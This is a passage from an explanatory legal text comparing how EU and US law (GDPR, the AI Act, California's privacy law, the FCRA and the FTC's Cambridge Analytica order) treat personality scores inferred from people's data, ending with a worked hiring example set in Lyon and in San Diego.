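People in the EU can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, including inferred scores, and ask where the data came from. In 2017 an American professor, David Carroll, used the older British law to request his voter profile from SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate. He received a partial answer. The British regulator ordered the company to provide the rest, and in January 2019 a court fined it £15,000 for failing to comply.

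The right to correct a score is less certain. A person can use a passport to correct a wrong date of birth, but if they dispute a record that software estimated their conscientiousness at the 20th percentile, the company can reply that the record accurately reports the estimate. Under European regulators' guidance on profiling, people may challenge both the category a company has put them in and the data behind it, but the guidance does not specify what evidence would settle a dispute about a trait. A person's own questionnaire results would be an obvious candidate.

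The right to object lets anyone stop profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. If a company relies on legitimate interests to profile someone for another purpose, that person must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and the GDPR's examples include online recruitment without human involvement. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells such scores therefore can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that its customers make the decisions. The same reasoning should apply to personality scores that recruiters follow without much thought. In 2025 the court ruled that a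 woman turned down by a mobile-phone company was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her credit score was produced. A company that claims trade secrets has to show them to a regulator or judge, who decides what to disclose.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR, including its definition of personal data and its rule on automated decisions.

### A right to reasonable inferences

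Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that these rights give people too little control over what companies conclude about them. Their examples include inferences about sexual orientation and susceptibility to depression from Facebook data. They set out a new right at length the following year. It would apply to high-risk inferences, which damage someone's privacy or reputation or are hard to verify, and which feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

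- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this particular decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An employer who scores applicants' posts would struggle with all three questions, whereas the developer of a self-discovery app could answer them much more easily.

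*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) rejects the moral premise. Its *Inference Principle* holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If that is right and the law should follow morality, privacy gives no reason to restrict such inferences. This is a serious challenge to treating every unwelcome inference as a privacy violation. But the principle's scope depends heavily on what counts as obtaining information legitimately, and it covers drawing inferences, not acting on them. An employer could respect everyone's privacy in Mainz's sense and still treat a rejected applicant unfairly.

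The proposal also faces practical objections, because regulators would have to decide which inferences are socially acceptable and companies would complain that the explanations give away their methods. The EU has not adopted it, although the SCHUFA judgment and the later judgment on explanations have achieved part of what it was meant to do.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans some uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones.

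Three of the bans in the European Union's AI Act come close to personality scoring. The ban on *social scoring* covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time from their social behaviour or from "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The first condition is close to Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. A recruiter who rejects a woman because of a score based on her posts to a parenting forum seems to meet that condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to private companies as well as public bodies. The recruiter could reply that a single assessment for one job is not a "social score", and no court has settled how far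 the ban applies to ordinary hiring.

The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum stresses that this ban is narrow. A system that based prisoners' risk scores only on their inferred traits would break the rule, but the Delft thesis proposed adding social-media data to an existing assessment. Such a combined system would probably not be banned but classed as high-risk, a category that includes police tools that assess personality traits.

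A third ban, on inferring employees' emotions, mostly does not apply to software that analyses written text, because the Commission reads it as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Breaking any of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch notes.

The Act classes software for evaluating job applicants as high-risk. It exempts some tools that do only minor preparatory work, but not tools that profile people, so a vendor cannot claim the exemption for personality scores. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk tool is a background check that combines an applicant's social network history with other records and returns a risk score. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone, such as a recruiter approving the result, does not change the classification,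 according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that the rules can also apply to British or American companies that assess candidates based in the EU.

High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and provide human oversight. Vendors will have to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for buyers, and employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a tool with a correlation of .3 could still be sold.

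None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
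| General application of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus also keeps a large exemption for private employers. Hiring software already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch by then and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

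The Act's right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems is in the part of the law that began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether an applicant can use this right before then.

### Limits on targeted advertising

Two other EU laws cover advertising. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads through profiling that uses the special categories of data, and from showing children any ads based on profiling. Personality is not a special category, so a platform may still aim a lively beauty ad at extraverted adults if it meets the GDPR's requirements. Whether it may target people by openness depends on the unsettled question, raised earlier, of when a trait reveals someone's politics.

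The EU's rules for political ads are much stricter. Since October 2025, anyone using personal data to target political ads online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Profiling with special-category data is banned even with consent. A campaign cannot scrape voters' posts, infer their openness and send them matching messages, as Cambridge Analytica offered to do with other Facebook data. It can still target people who have knowingly agreed, but Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply.

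### California's rule on inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to the European rules on profiling. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

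A state legislator asked whether people have a right to see inferences that a company has made itself. A company might argue that it never collected them from anyone. Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, answered for the state attorney general's office that people do have this right, because the law covers information collected *about* a consumer and not only information collected *from* one. An inference has to meet two conditions:

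1. The company drew it from one of the kinds of information listed in the law, such as online activity or purchases.
2. The company used it to build a profile of the person. Working out a full postcode to deliver a parcel, and then deleting it, does not count.

An inferred Big Five score used to rate someone clearly meets the second condition. Companies may keep the algorithm secret, but not an individual customer's score, unless they can show that the score is itself a trade secret. They cannot show this with only a vague reference to "proprietary information".

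Public posts complicate the first condition. When Bonta and Lee wrote their opinion, the law's exemption for publicly available information covered government records, such as property registers and professional licences. They concluded that an inference drawn from such records must be disclosed even though the records need not be. National Law Review's *California Attorney General Clarifies Inferences Are Personal Information* singles out this conclusion as an important part of the opinion.

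A wider exemption took effect in 2023 and also covers information that people have lawfully made available to the general public. The law probably no longer covers an openly published post, though it still covers one restricted to friends. By Bonta and Lee's reasoning, a score based on the public post is still personal information, and they said that the amendments, which had not yet taken effect, did not change their conclusions. But an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, and a company could argue that inferences drawn from exempt information are also exempt.

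California's right to delete covers information that a company collected *from* the consumer, so Californians may not be able to erase an inferred score even though they can see it.

### What the Federal Trade Commission punished

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices nationwide. Phillips notes that it charged Cambridge Analytica only with deception, so the case is of limited use as a precedent against secret personality scoring. The charges concerned the app's false promise about identifiable information and the company's claim to belong to a transatlantic data-protection scheme after its membership had lapsed. The commission did not decide whether it is unfair to score tens of millions of people who never used the app. A company that scores strangers' posts without making them any promises would not commit the same offence.

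The order of November 2019, which lasts for 20 years, went further than the charge by requiring Cambridge Analytica to delete both the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. Deleting the algorithms matters because a trained model's weights stay useful after the posts are gone. The order's practical effect was limited because the company was bankrupt and, according to Phillips, others still had the data or models based on it. Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled on similar terms.

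Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of an earlier order. Britain's regulator fined the company £500,000, the most the law allowed at the time.

### American rules on hiring

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older federal law, may limit secret scoring more than any privacy statute. It covers reports that an outside company compiles about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" for purposes such as employment. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get such a report and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. In 2011 the FTC treated a company that searched applicants' social media as subject to this law.

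The law may cover modern scoring software, but this is less certain. The federal consumer-finance regulator said in 2024 that it could, then withdrew that guidance in 2025. In January 2026 two job seekers sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, claiming that its applicant profiles are reports of this kind. The company denies scraping social media. The law does not apply to employers who score applicants themselves, which they can now do with just a chatbot and a list of applicants.

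American disability law raises a question similar to the one in C-184/20. Employers may not give medical examinations before making a job offer, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory counts as a medical examination because it can reveal mental disorders. An ordinary Big Five questionnaire is not designed to reveal them, but a neuroticism score marketed as a measure of mental stability would be harder to defend legally.

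Several states and cities have added rules on automated hiring. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment, and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's civil-rights rules have covered automated tools that measure applicants' personality since October 2025. New York City requires a yearly bias audit and advance notice to candidates. The audit compares results by sex and race but does not test whether the scores are accurate or stable, so the two products that Rhea and colleagues found unstable could pass it.

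Enforcement in New York has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

### One applicant in Lyon and San Diego

Suppose Nadia applies for a job as a night manager at a large hotel chain. The chain pays a software company to score her public posts, receives a low score for conscientiousness and rejects her without telling her any of this.

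In Lyon, the chain has almost certainly broken the law. It needed a legal basis for the scoring. Under joint guidance from European regulators, employers should not assume they may use an applicant's profile just because it is public. They may collect only what is necessary and relevant to the job, and should inform applicants first. French labour law also forbids collecting information about applicants by any method they have not been told about. If the recruiter simply followed the score, both the chain and the software company may have breached the rule on automated decisions. Nadia could also argue that the scoring was a form of banned social scoring, but that claim is less certain.

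In San Diego, her best argument is that the software company produced a report that required her written permission. Unlike most other states' privacy laws, California's covers job applicants and should entitle her to see the score. If the hotel chain had used its own software, she would have to rely mainly on the privacy law and on rules against discrimination. In a state without a law like California's, in-house scoring might well be legal.

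| Question | Lyon | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chain have to tell her first? | Yes | Probably, because it used an outside company |
| Can she see the score? | Yes, normally within a month | Probably, within 45 to 90 days |
| Can she dispute it? | Yes, but it is unclear what would prove it wrong | Yes, if the score counts as a consumer report; the proof is equally unclear |
| Can she insist on a human decision? | Yes, if the software effectively decided | Not yet; from January 2027, new state rules offer an opt-out or appeal in some cases |

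The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Nadia could also claim compensation. But somebody has to find out about the scoring first, and a rejection email gives her no reason to suspect it. In either city, she could send the chain a written request for everything it holds about her, specifically including inferences and scores.
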